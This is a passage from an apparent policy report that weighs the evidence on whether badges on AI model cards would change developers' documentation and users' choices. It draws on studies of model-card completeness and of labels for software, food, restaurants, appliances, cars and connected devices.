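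The experiments took place in 2023, when people still chose most packages themselves. Coding agents now select and install software with little human oversight. Shen and Sood propose giving such agents a choice of packages with different star counts to test whether they are easier to sway than people. The same test would work with badges on model cards.

### What developers leave out of their cards

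Badges could also change what developers write in model cards, many of which are incomplete. Liang and colleagues found that 74% of cards had a section on training in 2022, but far fewer covered evaluation or limitations. Later counts vary widely, but in all but one, fewer than a fifth of models had information about risks.

| Count | Models | With information on evaluation | With information on limits or risks |
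|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 data | 32,111 that had a card | 15.4% | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024 data | 456,545 usable models, with or without a card | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| Kadasi and colleagues, 2024 data | 500 most downloaded for sentiment analysis | About 26% | 4% |
| Chae and colleagues, 2026 data | 500 most downloaded overall | Not counted | 75.2% |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) | About 97,900 | – | 16.7% on technical limits, 9.8% on safety risks |

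The 75.2% is so high partly because the most popular models come from large companies, and partly because a card counted if it contained just one term from a list of safety-related words. The 2.2% comes from a stricter method. Some programs for training models automatically create a card and fill its sections with placeholders such as "More information needed". Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, removed these placeholders before counting. They also included models without any card, which lowered their figure, but even after adjusting for that, they found much less about risks than Liang and colleagues did. The fall from 17.4% to 2.2% therefore doesn't show that developers became more secretive.

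Placeholder text would be a problem for any badge based on completeness, because a program that checks only whether each section exists would give the badge to a card whose sections all contain only "More information needed".

Sections with real text can also contain very little useful information. In a review of 100 Hugging Face cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Many mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but few described them in depth. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) quotes warnings such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which are true of almost any model. To judge whether a model is safe for a given use, a developer would need to know which mistakes it makes and how often.

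Chakraborti and colleagues also examined whether developers who test their models say more about risks. Among 7,092 models with open training data, the odds of describing risks were about two and a half times as high if the card also reported an evaluation. But on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks, models with higher scores were less likely to have cards that described risks. Among 789 models there, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds of describing risks, after the researchers allowed for factors such as the model's size and the developer's team. Only about 70 of the 789 cards described risks, so the exact figure is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a capability badge could draw users towards models whose cards are less likely to describe risks.

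### Prompts, templates and automatic text

A hub could make model cards easier to write before offering developers a reward for better ones. The simplest way to try this is to give developers a name and a format, as Hugging Face does with its model cards and its guide to writing them. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and company websites for 22 kinds of information, based on Mitchell and colleagues' template. Eighteen of the 22 kinds appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The Hugging Face cards had about as much information as GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards.

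Cards did better on GitHub when developers had chosen the format themselves, and so did cards from companies. The format may have helped, but developers who seek out a template probably already care more about documentation. A voluntary badge would attract the same kind of developer, so its holders would look good even if the badge hadn't changed what they did.

Bhat and colleagues then built a tool that shows the sections of a model card beside the developer's code. It explains what each section is for, links to good examples and points out empty sections before the developer exports the card. They asked 16 people to improve an incomplete card, eight of them with the tool. Three of those eight added something about ethics, such as the model's use of data on race, while none of the other eight did.

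The difference is encouraging but could be luck. If the tool had no effect, all three of those people would still have ended up in the group that had it about one time in ten. The researchers had also told everyone about model cards beforehand, so the study provides little evidence about developers who have never thought about them. The tool didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in each card, 24 per group, and people with the tool corrected nine, compared with ten in the other group.

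Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes a survey of eight people in which respondents said the section on bias, risks and limitations was among the first they looked at and the hardest to write. The company added suggested text for that section to its card-writing tool, which it released in December 2022 with a new template. It says this increased the number of cards but gives no figures.

Schölzel followed cards on the hub until September 2023 and found that they grew longer from about the middle of that year. The new tool may have contributed, although the growth began six months after its release, when interest in AI was already rising quickly. The share of cards with a section on risk, bias or safety rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over three years. Developers rarely changed a card much once they had finished it. A new badge might therefore affect the cards of future models more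 than those of the millions of models already on the hub, unless developers valued it enough to revise their old cards.

Automation has had a clearer but narrow effect. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact. In 542 of them, the text matched a template from two Hugging Face training tools that estimate carbon emissions and write the section automatically. Developers will evidently publish information that takes them no effort to produce. But a training tool can't determine what happens when a clinic uses the model to advise patients. Someone has to think about the risks and test for them, and a badge would have to be worth that effort for developers.

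### Badges on code

Programmers have more experience with badges than AI developers do. Many software projects display badges above their documentation, for example to show that the latest version passed its automatic tests. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) studied nearly 300,000 projects in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Badges for passing builds, test coverage and up-to-date components were mostly reliable. Projects that displayed them tended to have more tests, better contributions from outsiders and newer components. Improvements that accompanied a badge did not always last.

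These badges have an advantage over most marks on model cards because an outside service usually generates them from the project's current state. If a programmer breaks something, the badge can turn red within hours. Know Center's seal for AI products, by contrast, lasts 24 months. A hub could copy the software approach by rerunning a test whenever a developer uploads a new version of a model and changing the badge if the result is worse.

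GitHub also awards badges to people for achievements such as answering questions or having code accepted. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) found that these badges were poor guides to developers' qualities and that introducing them had no effect on behaviour, except for one badge. The researchers asked developers what other people could learn from the badges, got only 31 usable answers and concluded that the community may have no clear idea. GitHub had invented the achievements and awarded the badges automatically, whereas projects in the npm study had chosen badges for work that programmers already valued, such as testing. That difference may explain why only the npm badges were associated with better work.

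The npm result is harder to interpret because a team may add a testing badge in the same week that it overhauls its tests. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are undergoing an overhaul that adds 30 tests to each. Fifteen of these 20 add a badge, as do five of the other 80. The projects with a badge then gain 22.5 tests on average and those without one gain about two, even if the badge itself does nothing. Comparing projects with and without badges doesn't solve the problem, because the owners decided when to add them. Assigning badges by lottery would spread the overhauls about evenly between the two groups.

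### Open-data badges in journals

In January 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* began awarding a badge to articles whose authors made their data public. Kidwell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* that fewer than 3% of the journal's articles had offered open data before then, compared with 39% in the first half of 2015. Similar journals without badges saw no such change.

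*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal. For 80 articles, authors received an email that offered them a badge for sharing their data, and for another 80 they received an email without the offer. Each group shared two datasets.

Some of the contrast probably comes from the before-and-after study design. *Psychological Science* changed its rules on statistics and on reporting methods when it introduced badges, so its authors were responding to several reforms at once. Researchers who already planned to share their data could also have chosen the journal because it would reward them for it, which would raise the journal's figures without any more scientists sharing data. Comparison journals can reveal a field-wide trend, but they can't separate the badge's effect from these other causes.

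Shen and Sood found the same problem in their own data on Python packages. When they followed downloads over time, a rise in a package's downloads predicted further rises, as if popularity attracted more users. But when they raised the download counts of randomly chosen packages, no further rise followed. The earlier pattern presumably arose because whatever first made a package popular, such as a useful new feature, kept attracting users.

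The trial at *BMJ Open* is also weak evidence. With two datasets in each group, its results are compatible with anything from a 90% cut in the odds of sharing to a ninefold increase. Medical researchers may also be unable to publish patients' records, whatever the reward. Emailing one author doesn't change what that author's colleagues expect, though displaying badges on many articles might. A model hub could test for this effect by introducing a badge to different groups of developers in random order, perhaps to developers of speech models several months before developers of image models. It could then compare the cards that each group wrote in the meantime, and check whether the new sections on risk contained anything that users could act on.

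## What labels did for food, restaurants, apps and connected devices

Foods and restaurants have had labels for much longer than AI models have, so researchers can compare sales, recipes and inspection scores from before and after a label appeared. This can show whether buyers switched to better products, whether producers improved theirs, and which change was larger.

### Diets and recipes

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries, published between 1990 and 2014. The studies covered labels on packages, menus and supermarket shelves. Some measured what people bought or ate, and a few measured what producers put into their products.

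| Who changed | What changed | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Buyers | Total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Buyers | Other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Buyers | Vegetables | +13.5% | 2.4% to 24.6% | 5 |
| Producers | Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
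| Producers | Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

The largest reported change came from producers, who cut trans fat by nearly two thirds, though that figure pools only three results. Labels may have caused only part of the cut, because health campaigns and legal limits also pushed producers to drop trans fat during those years, and many of the 60 studies did not assign labels at random.

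Producers also seem to have made the easiest changes. In *Front and center* (2018), Tufts University's summary of the research, senior author Dariush Mozaffarian points out that sodium and trans fat are additives, which producers may find easier to alter than the fat or calories naturally present in ingredients. Labels had no significant effect on the calories, saturated fat or fibre in products, although few studies had checked. There were also too few studies to tell whether labels improved anyone's health.

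### Sixty French supermarkets

A randomised trial gives a firmer estimate of how labels affect buyers. In 2016, French health authorities wanted to know which of four front-of-pack labels to endorse. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of each label in ten randomly chosen supermarkets, with another 20 as controls. Assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products, including pizzas, pastries, bread and canned meals. The researchers compared the purchases of about 172,000 loyalty-card holders with those from the same weeks a year earlier.

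Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E, did best. Purchases of products in the healthiest third of their category rose by 14%, or about one extra purchase for every 48 shoppers in each category over six weeks. Purchases of the least healthy third did not fall detectably.

Dubois and colleagues also scored each shopper's basket on a British nutrition scale that runs from −15 (best) to 40 (worst). Nutri-Score improved the average basket by 0.142 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. They call this a 2.5% improvement, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The change was tiny, about a fiftieth of the standard deviation across products.

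An earlier laboratory experiment tested the same four labels. Participants chose food for their households from a catalogue, then chose again with labels added, and had to buy some of what they picked. The table compares the two experiments. It also shows the share of shoppers who could rank three products by nutritional quality, first using the information on the back of the pack and later, in the stores with labels, using the new label.

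| Label | Improvement in the laboratory, in points | Improvement in supermarkets, in points | Correct ranking before | Correct ranking with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score (one grade) | 2.65 | 0.142 | 56% | 89% |
| Nutri-Couleurs (a traffic light for each nutrient) | 1.40 | 0.115 | 61% | 28% |
| Nutri-Repère (a bar for each nutrient) | 1.02 | 0.024 | 61% | 21% |
| SENS (one coloured symbol) | 0.81 | 0.062 | 65% | 79% |

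On average, the effects were 17 times as large in the laboratory. Nutri-Score ranked first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both experiments, so laboratory tests are probably useful for choosing between labels even if they greatly overstate the labels' effects.

Nearly nine in ten shoppers could use Nutri-Score to rank products when an interviewer asked them to, so misunderstanding can't explain why it had so little effect. But only 48% of the shoppers interviewed had noticed labels on the shelves. Dubois and colleagues suggest several other reasons why the label had less effect in supermarkets than in the laboratory. The laboratory participants had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, every product in it had a label, and they knew that researchers were studying their choices. Supermarket shoppers may also have returned to their habits after the first few weeks.

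The experiments in which people rated an invented AI system with and without a label are more like the laboratory food studies than the supermarket one. The 17-fold gap between laboratory and supermarket results may not apply to AI, but real badges will probably change fewer choices than those ratings suggest. Forecasts based on laboratory results need the same caution. Another research team used such results to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths in France, and Dubois and colleagues want that calculation repeated with their much smaller figures.

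Nutri-Score had the largest effect on fresh prepared foods, the category in which products differed most in nutritional quality. This may be chance, since there were only four categories, but it makes sense that a label has more effect when buyers have a clearly better product to switch to. The trial couldn't show whether producers would improve their recipes, because existing products carried the stickers for only ten weeks.

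### Chile's warning labels

Chile provides evidence on both buyers and producers. Since June 2016, its law has required a warning on packaged food that exceeds set limits for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereals using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers and the nutrition tables of 94 products.

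After the law took effect, sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26.4% relative to cereals without one. To find out why, Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina, where cereals had no warnings, to estimate how much sugar and how many calories each cereal contained. Cereals that people wrongly thought were low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to cereals without a warning, and the loss lasted. Sales of cereals that people already thought were high in calories dipped but recovered within about six months. The warnings therefore worked mainly by giving people new information.

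Producers responded too. Of the 55 cereals that had been over the calorie limit, 13 fell below it by 2018, and eight of those ended up right at the limit. Of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit, nine got below it, six of them by no more than 2.5 grams. This clustering just inside a threshold is called bunching, and we would expect a pass mark to cause it.

The bunching still made cereals healthier on average. If people had kept buying the same cereals as before, the new recipes would have cut the sugar in them by 11.5% and the calories by 2.8%. Barahona and colleagues also used a model of the market to estimate that, if producers had done nothing, buyers' switching would have reduced sugar intake from cereal by 6.8% and calories by 0.6%. Producers' changes therefore seem to have reduced sugar and calories more than buyers' did, although some producers might have changed their recipes without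 the law.

The comparison between switching and new recipes changes when the model also counts price and taste. Switching alone was worth $0.27 a year to the average customer. The gain fell to $0.25 when producers could also adjust their prices, and rose to $0.46 when they could change their recipes as well. New recipes added $0.21, slightly less than switching did, because they also made cereals more expensive. These values assume that a reformulated cereal tastes the same.

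Bunching also made the absence of a warning less informative. As more cereals fell just under the sugar limit, the average unlabelled cereal contained more sugar. In the model, this offset the benefit of the lower-sugar recipes, and the health gain came from calories. Interviews in Chile suggested that consumers hadn't realised products might be bunching at the limits. The warnings achieved only 8% of the gain that would have come if everyone had known exactly what was in each cereal.

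A pass mark that sorts existing products well can be too lenient to improve them. Looking only at sugar, Barahona and colleagues calculated that a limit of 16.5 grams would be best if producers never changed their recipes, because it would tell buyers the most. If producers could respond, the best limit would be 8.5 grams, and consumers would gain 20% more than under the higher limit. The same problem could arise when choosing a pass mark for a badge.

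Results for other foods depended on how hard a recipe was to change. *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law*, a study of products on sale between 2013 and 2019, found large falls in the sugar declared on cereals, dairy products and sugary drinks, but very little change in pastries, desserts and ice cream. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle estimated that consumers cut their sugar intake by 9% and their calories by 6% across categories. People mostly switched to another product of the same kind, such as a different cereal.

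Chile's label may influence buyers partly because it marks bad products, whereas a badge marks good ones. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a review of 156 studies, estimated that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light labels. The two figures come partly from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

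### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month, Los Angeles County had voted to make restaurants display a card in the window showing their latest hygiene inspection grade. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors issued cards throughout the county, but each city decided whether its restaurants had to display them.

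Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants had hygiene grade cards, their revenue didn't change when their hygiene scores did. Where restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Where restaurants could choose whether to display their grades, revenue at those with an A rose by 3.3%, and those with a B or C did not do detectably worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners who saw no card assumed an inspector hadn't visited yet, so restaurants could hide poor grades without losing customers. Pfeuffer's participants were similarly forgiving when rating products without an AI label.

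Restaurant inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where displaying the cards was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. Most cities made display compulsory within the year, and restaurants in the others may have been preparing for the same rule, so the small difference is weak evidence that voluntary cards work nearly as well.

Higher scores didn't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. After the cards arrived, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Some may have cleaned just enough to reach it, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. They therefore checked hospital records and found that the cards had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They concluded that inspectors had become more lenient but restaurants had also improved.

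### A salmonella outbreak

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited its 20% figure in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The researchers had planned to use hospital admissions to test a grading system in Seattle, and wanted to know why the Los Angeles data had given such a clear result. They could reproduce that result from the original data, but it did not hold up when they extended the data and corrected the method.

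Jin and Leslie studied the years from 1995 to 1999, but records going back to 1983 show that a large salmonella outbreak hit Southern California before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the first grade cards went up. They also fell sharply in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, as if grading had begun there in 1998, they found nearly the same apparent effect as in Los Angeles.

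The original statistical model made the problem worse. It was meant to compare Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive illness, but it assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Suppose food-borne admissions fell by 20% both in Los Angeles and in neighbouring counties, while other digestive admissions stayed the same everywhere. A full comparison would subtract the neighbours' fall and find no effect. The original model would not subtract it, and would attribute a 20% reduction to the grades. When Ho and colleagues removed the assumption of a shared trend, the estimated effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they made the same correction after adding campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

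The grades may still have prevented illness. Los Angeles County had only about 300 to 400 such admissions a year, so a few outbreaks could change the total considerably. In the working-paper version, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better methods can't reliably detect even a substantial effect in these data. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City*, a 2018 Food Safety News report, describes a more favourable result in that city, where 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before.

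Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in a 2019 reply. They confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and Northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioning whether grades in one county could have reduced illness by 20% across the whole region at once. The outbreak seems the simpler explanation, since it accounts for the timing without assuming that restaurants responded to a rule that didn't apply to them.

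Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue finding does not depend on the hospital data, so there is still good evidence that diners responded. The case that restaurants became cleaner is now weaker, because Jin and Leslie had relied mainly on the hospital data to answer the suspicion that inspectors were simply giving higher scores. The Los Angeles evidence is therefore stronger for a change in buyers' behaviour than in restaurants' hygiene, whereas in Chile, changes to recipes show that producers responded.

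Grades can also become so generous that the top grade carries little information. According to NBC San Diego, 96.4% of inspections in Los Angeles County and 99.2% in San Diego County scored 90 or more, compared with 64% in San Francisco. The three places score differently, so the figures don't show where kitchens are cleanest. Diners can still treat the rare B as a warning where restaurants must display their grades, but a restaurant with a B may show nothing if display is voluntary.

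Maricopa County in Arizona began trying voluntary restaurant grades in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with poor results tended not to disclose, as expected, but those with a high A were also less likely to disclose than those with a low A. The researchers think the best restaurants may have withheld their grades to suggest that they didn't need them. The finding conflicts with unravelling, the prediction that the best sellers disclose first, so a product without a badge may be either excellent or poor.

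Where people see a grade can matter as well. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages reduced purchase intentions for low scorers by 12% compared with higher scorers. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. Because the city was already publishing the scores, much of the effect came from showing them to people who were deciding where to eat.

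### Apps and connected devices

Software labels are newer than food labels, and their designs differ in ways that matter for AI. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for new and updated App Store apps. The label lists the kinds of data an app collects and shows whether the developer links that data to the user's identity or uses it to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple relies on developers' answers and tells users that it has not verified them.

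A developer who would rather not disclose what an app collects can't leave off Apple's privacy label, but can fill it in wrongly. Some mistakes may be honest, because apps often contain advertising or analytics code from other companies, and a small developer may not know everything that code collects. The label appears below the screenshots and description on an app's page, where a hurried user may never see it. Erlei and colleagues mention Apple's labels among the mechanisms meant to help users judge hidden qualities, and say such mechanisms often fail because companies report selectively or the information takes too much effort to use.

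Labels for connected devices, such as cameras, doorbells and routers, rely more on outside tests. The Singapore government's cybersecurity label, launched in 2020, has four levels. The first two rely mainly on the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets requirements such as having no shared default password and receiving security updates. The upper two add tests by an independent laboratory. The label is compulsory for Wi-Fi routers and voluntary for most other devices, so the scheme both sets a legal minimum and rewards manufacturers that do more.

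In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission approved rules for the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for connected devices. An accredited laboratory must test each product. Shoppers can scan a code next to the label's shield logo to open a page with details such as how long the manufacturer will supply security updates. Unlike the printed logo, the page can be updated if someone discovers a flaw after the device leaves the factory.

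### How similar AI models are

The schemes differ from one another, and from badges on model cards, in several ways that affect how much a label can do.

| Label | What it measures | Can the product change after labelling? | How often people choose | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's food warnings | Sugar, calories, sodium and saturated fat | Only if the producer changes the recipe | Often | Yes |
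| Los Angeles hygiene grades | A kitchen on the day of inspection | Yes, daily | Often | In most of the county by the end of 1998 |
| Apple's privacy labels | The developer's account of how it uses data | Yes, with any update | Usually once per app | Yes |
| Singapore's device label | Security features, with laboratory tests at the upper levels | Yes, with any update | Every few years | For Wi-Fi routers |
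| Badges on model cards | Scores, released files or company procedures | A hosted model can; a downloaded file stays the same | Often once per project | No |

AI models differ from these products most in how well they can be measured. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a cereal, and the next box will contain about the same amount. A benchmark also gives a model an exact score, but that score may not show a clinic how the model will answer its own patients. Erlei and colleagues point out that most evidence on disclosure comes from products that are comparatively simple to regulate. Badges for energy use or openness are the most like food labels, because outsiders can measure the electricity use and inspect the files. A general safety badge is more like a restaurant hygiene grade, which combines many observations from one visit and depends on the inspector's judgement.

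Food labels also suggest which improvements to expect. Producers removed additives, and cereal makers reformulated where they could keep the taste. An AI developer can likewise add a licence or fill in a missing section of the card without changing the model. Making a model safer in long conversations is harder because it may also change how the model answers harmless questions, much as taking sugar out of ice cream changes its taste. A badge that combines both kinds of work in one score would probably lead developers to do more of the easy kind.

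Whether a model stays the same after labelling depends on how people get it. Someone who downloads a particular version has a fixed file, so test results for that file still apply, at least until they train it further. A company that offers a model over the internet can change it overnight, so its users may be relying on an outdated test, like diners looking at a restaurant grade from months ago. Los Angeles restaurants, though, had about two unannounced inspections a year. A badge for a hosted model needs similar repeat tests, or at least the date and exact version of the model tested.

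Repeated purchases gave Chile's cereal makers a quick reason to act. The average customer in the Walmart data bought cereal 11 times in the year before the law, so a warning had many chances to affect sales. A company that builds a product on a model may not choose again for years, because switching means rewriting and retesting its software. A badge that appears after that choice has little influence. But the company has reason to spend weeks on such a lasting choice, while a shopper may choose a pizza in seconds. The small effects in French supermarkets may therefore be a better guide to casual users of a model hub than to a hospital's purchasing department.

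For developers with poor results, the most important difference is probably that they can leave a badge off the model card. Chile's cereal makers could avoid a warning only by changing the recipe, and a restaurant with a C had to show it in cities that required display. Chile's results are therefore stronger evidence for compulsory warnings on AI models than for the optional badges that model cards carry now.

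Even without a new law, a model hub could require every chat model above a certain number of downloads to display its result on the same safety test, even if the result is bad. Developers could avoid the rule by moving to another hub, so it would work best on a hub they depend on.

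## When producers met the test and missed its purpose: cars, appliances and hospitals

Chile's cereal makers cut sugar only enough to get just within the limit, but the reduction was real. Other producers have earned good ratings while giving buyers much less than the ratings suggested. Some neglected whatever the test left out, some performed well only during the test, and some chose or reported their own results. In each case, someone eventually compared the rating with evidence from outside the test.

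| Label | What people wanted | What the label measured | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US small overlap crash rating | Protection for everyone in the front seats | Crashes on the driver's side | Crashes on the passenger's side |
| Energy Star | Efficient appliances | Whether a model met a threshold | Energy data for all models on sale |
| EU fuel rating | Low fuel use on the road | Fuel use in a laboratory | Drivers' fuel purchases |
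| Heart surgery report cards | Better care for heart patients | Deaths among patients who had surgery | Records of heart attack patients, with or without surgery |
| US nursing home stars | Good care | Inspections and the homes' own reports | Payrolls and hospital bills |

### The passenger's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. The test resembles clipping a tree or an oncoming car, which is dangerous because the impact misses the car's main front structure.

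According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good". IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with that rating. One performed at the level of "good", three at "acceptable", two at "marginal" and one at "poor". In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the damage reached 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened.

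With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and one other model looked different on the two sides. Two more were clearly weaker on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side. Those two looked symmetrical, so even a buyer who looked under the bumper would have missed the difference.

The manufacturers hadn't cheated, because IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner, since every car has a driver. The improvement for drivers is hard to dismiss as gaming, because a car has to withstand a real collision to pass. Nothing in the study suggests that passengers became less safe. The rating therefore probably did more good than harm, although crash tests alone can't show how many lives it saved.

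IIHS also ran an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs. Both the RAV4 and the other SUV did well. IIHS says this is because manufacturers design many models for sale worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side. No other organisation ran the newer test, so manufacturers had no such reason to strengthen both sides against it.

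IIHS began rating passenger protection in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. Auto Connected Car's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reports that ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned "good" and none had the weak structures found in the SUVs. The midsize cars were different and mostly newer vehicles, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wider test caused the improvement.

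### Refrigerators at the threshold

Energy Star is a voluntary label that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives to energy-efficient products. To qualify, a refrigerator had to use at least 15% less electricity than the legal maximum for its type from 2004, and at least 20% less from April 2008. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examined refrigerator models on sale between 2003 and 2011. Most just met either the legal standard or the Energy Star requirement. Few exceeded the Energy Star requirement unless the EPA had announced a stricter one, as we would expect from the earlier threshold arithmetic.

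Even with this bunching, models that met the 2008 requirement used an average of 504 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 615 for models that had never qualified, although the certified ones were slightly larger. Some of that difference might have existed without the label. But manufacturers got a year's notice of each new requirement and brought out models that met it within that year. Raising the requirement therefore seems to have been an effective fix, at least for products near the threshold. Houde mentions, however, that manufacturers may hold back better technology so that the EPA doesn't raise the requirement further.

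A refrigerator's electricity limit depends on its size and features, so a large one with an ice maker can earn the star while using more electricity than a small one without the star. Certified models were also more likely to have stainless steel finishes and metal door handles, which save no energy. Houde thinks manufacturers bundled these features with the star to appeal to customers who would pay more.

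Houde used the April 2008 change to separate the Energy Star label's effect on price from that of features such as door handles. That month, 1,193 models at a large retailer lost their certification but were otherwise unchanged. Their list prices fell by about 2% to 6% relative to other models, and the prices customers paid fell by about 1% to 3%. Much of this relative drop occurred because the other models' prices rose.

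*How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) is directly relevant to the fear that a badge stops people from reading further. American refrigerators carry a compulsory label with detailed energy costs, and some also carry the Energy Star badge. The star seemed to make some buyers pay attention to energy use, but it may have led others to skip the detailed label. Buyers who relied on the star were willing to pay far more for it than they could expect to save on electricity.

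Evidence on the net effect is mixed. In a 2013 draft of *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde reported that Energy Star performed "surprisingly well" on economic efficiency in simulations of the refrigerator market. The published version calls the programme's economic effectiveness ambiguous. For most of the programme's history, manufacturers could certify products by sending the EPA a list. After government investigators found in 2010 that certification was too lenient, the EPA introduced independent testing for some products.

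### Fuel economy in the laboratory

Until 2017, European fuel ratings came from a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Manufacturers paid the test centres, and the rules didn't expressly forbid them to modify the cars. They taped over the gaps between body panels, took off wing mirrors and overinflated the tyres.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel-consumption ratings with 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of whom drove company cars. Cars released before 2007 used roughly 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than their ratings indicated, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4, while actual consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and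 Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement was false.

Drivers who don't pay for their own fuel may use more of it, but that would widen the gap in every year, so it doesn't explain why the gap grew. The gap grew at all ten brands with the most data, and by about the same amount across models. A buyer comparing two new cars could therefore still have picked the more economical one, although both would have used more fuel than promised.

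Consumer labels had used the same test for about a decade before the gap began to widen. In 2007, the EU announced limits on each manufacturer's average emissions, calculated from the fuel ratings, and several countries began to tax cars by those ratings. If manufacturers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. The limits applied to every manufacturer, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, but the timing suggests that fines and taxes made gaming the test worthwhile, which buyers' interest in the label had not done.

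In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers gained from the gaming even if it completely fooled them. Manufacturers avoided some of the cost of meeting the limits and passed the saving on in lower prices, which outweighed the harm from buyers' mistakes. They reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2021. The gaming harmed the climate, because emissions cuts worth about $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014 existed only on paper. In simulations without a legal limit, buyers lost because manufacturers could charge more for efficiency that didn't exist. Users of AI models with voluntary badges are closer to these buyers.

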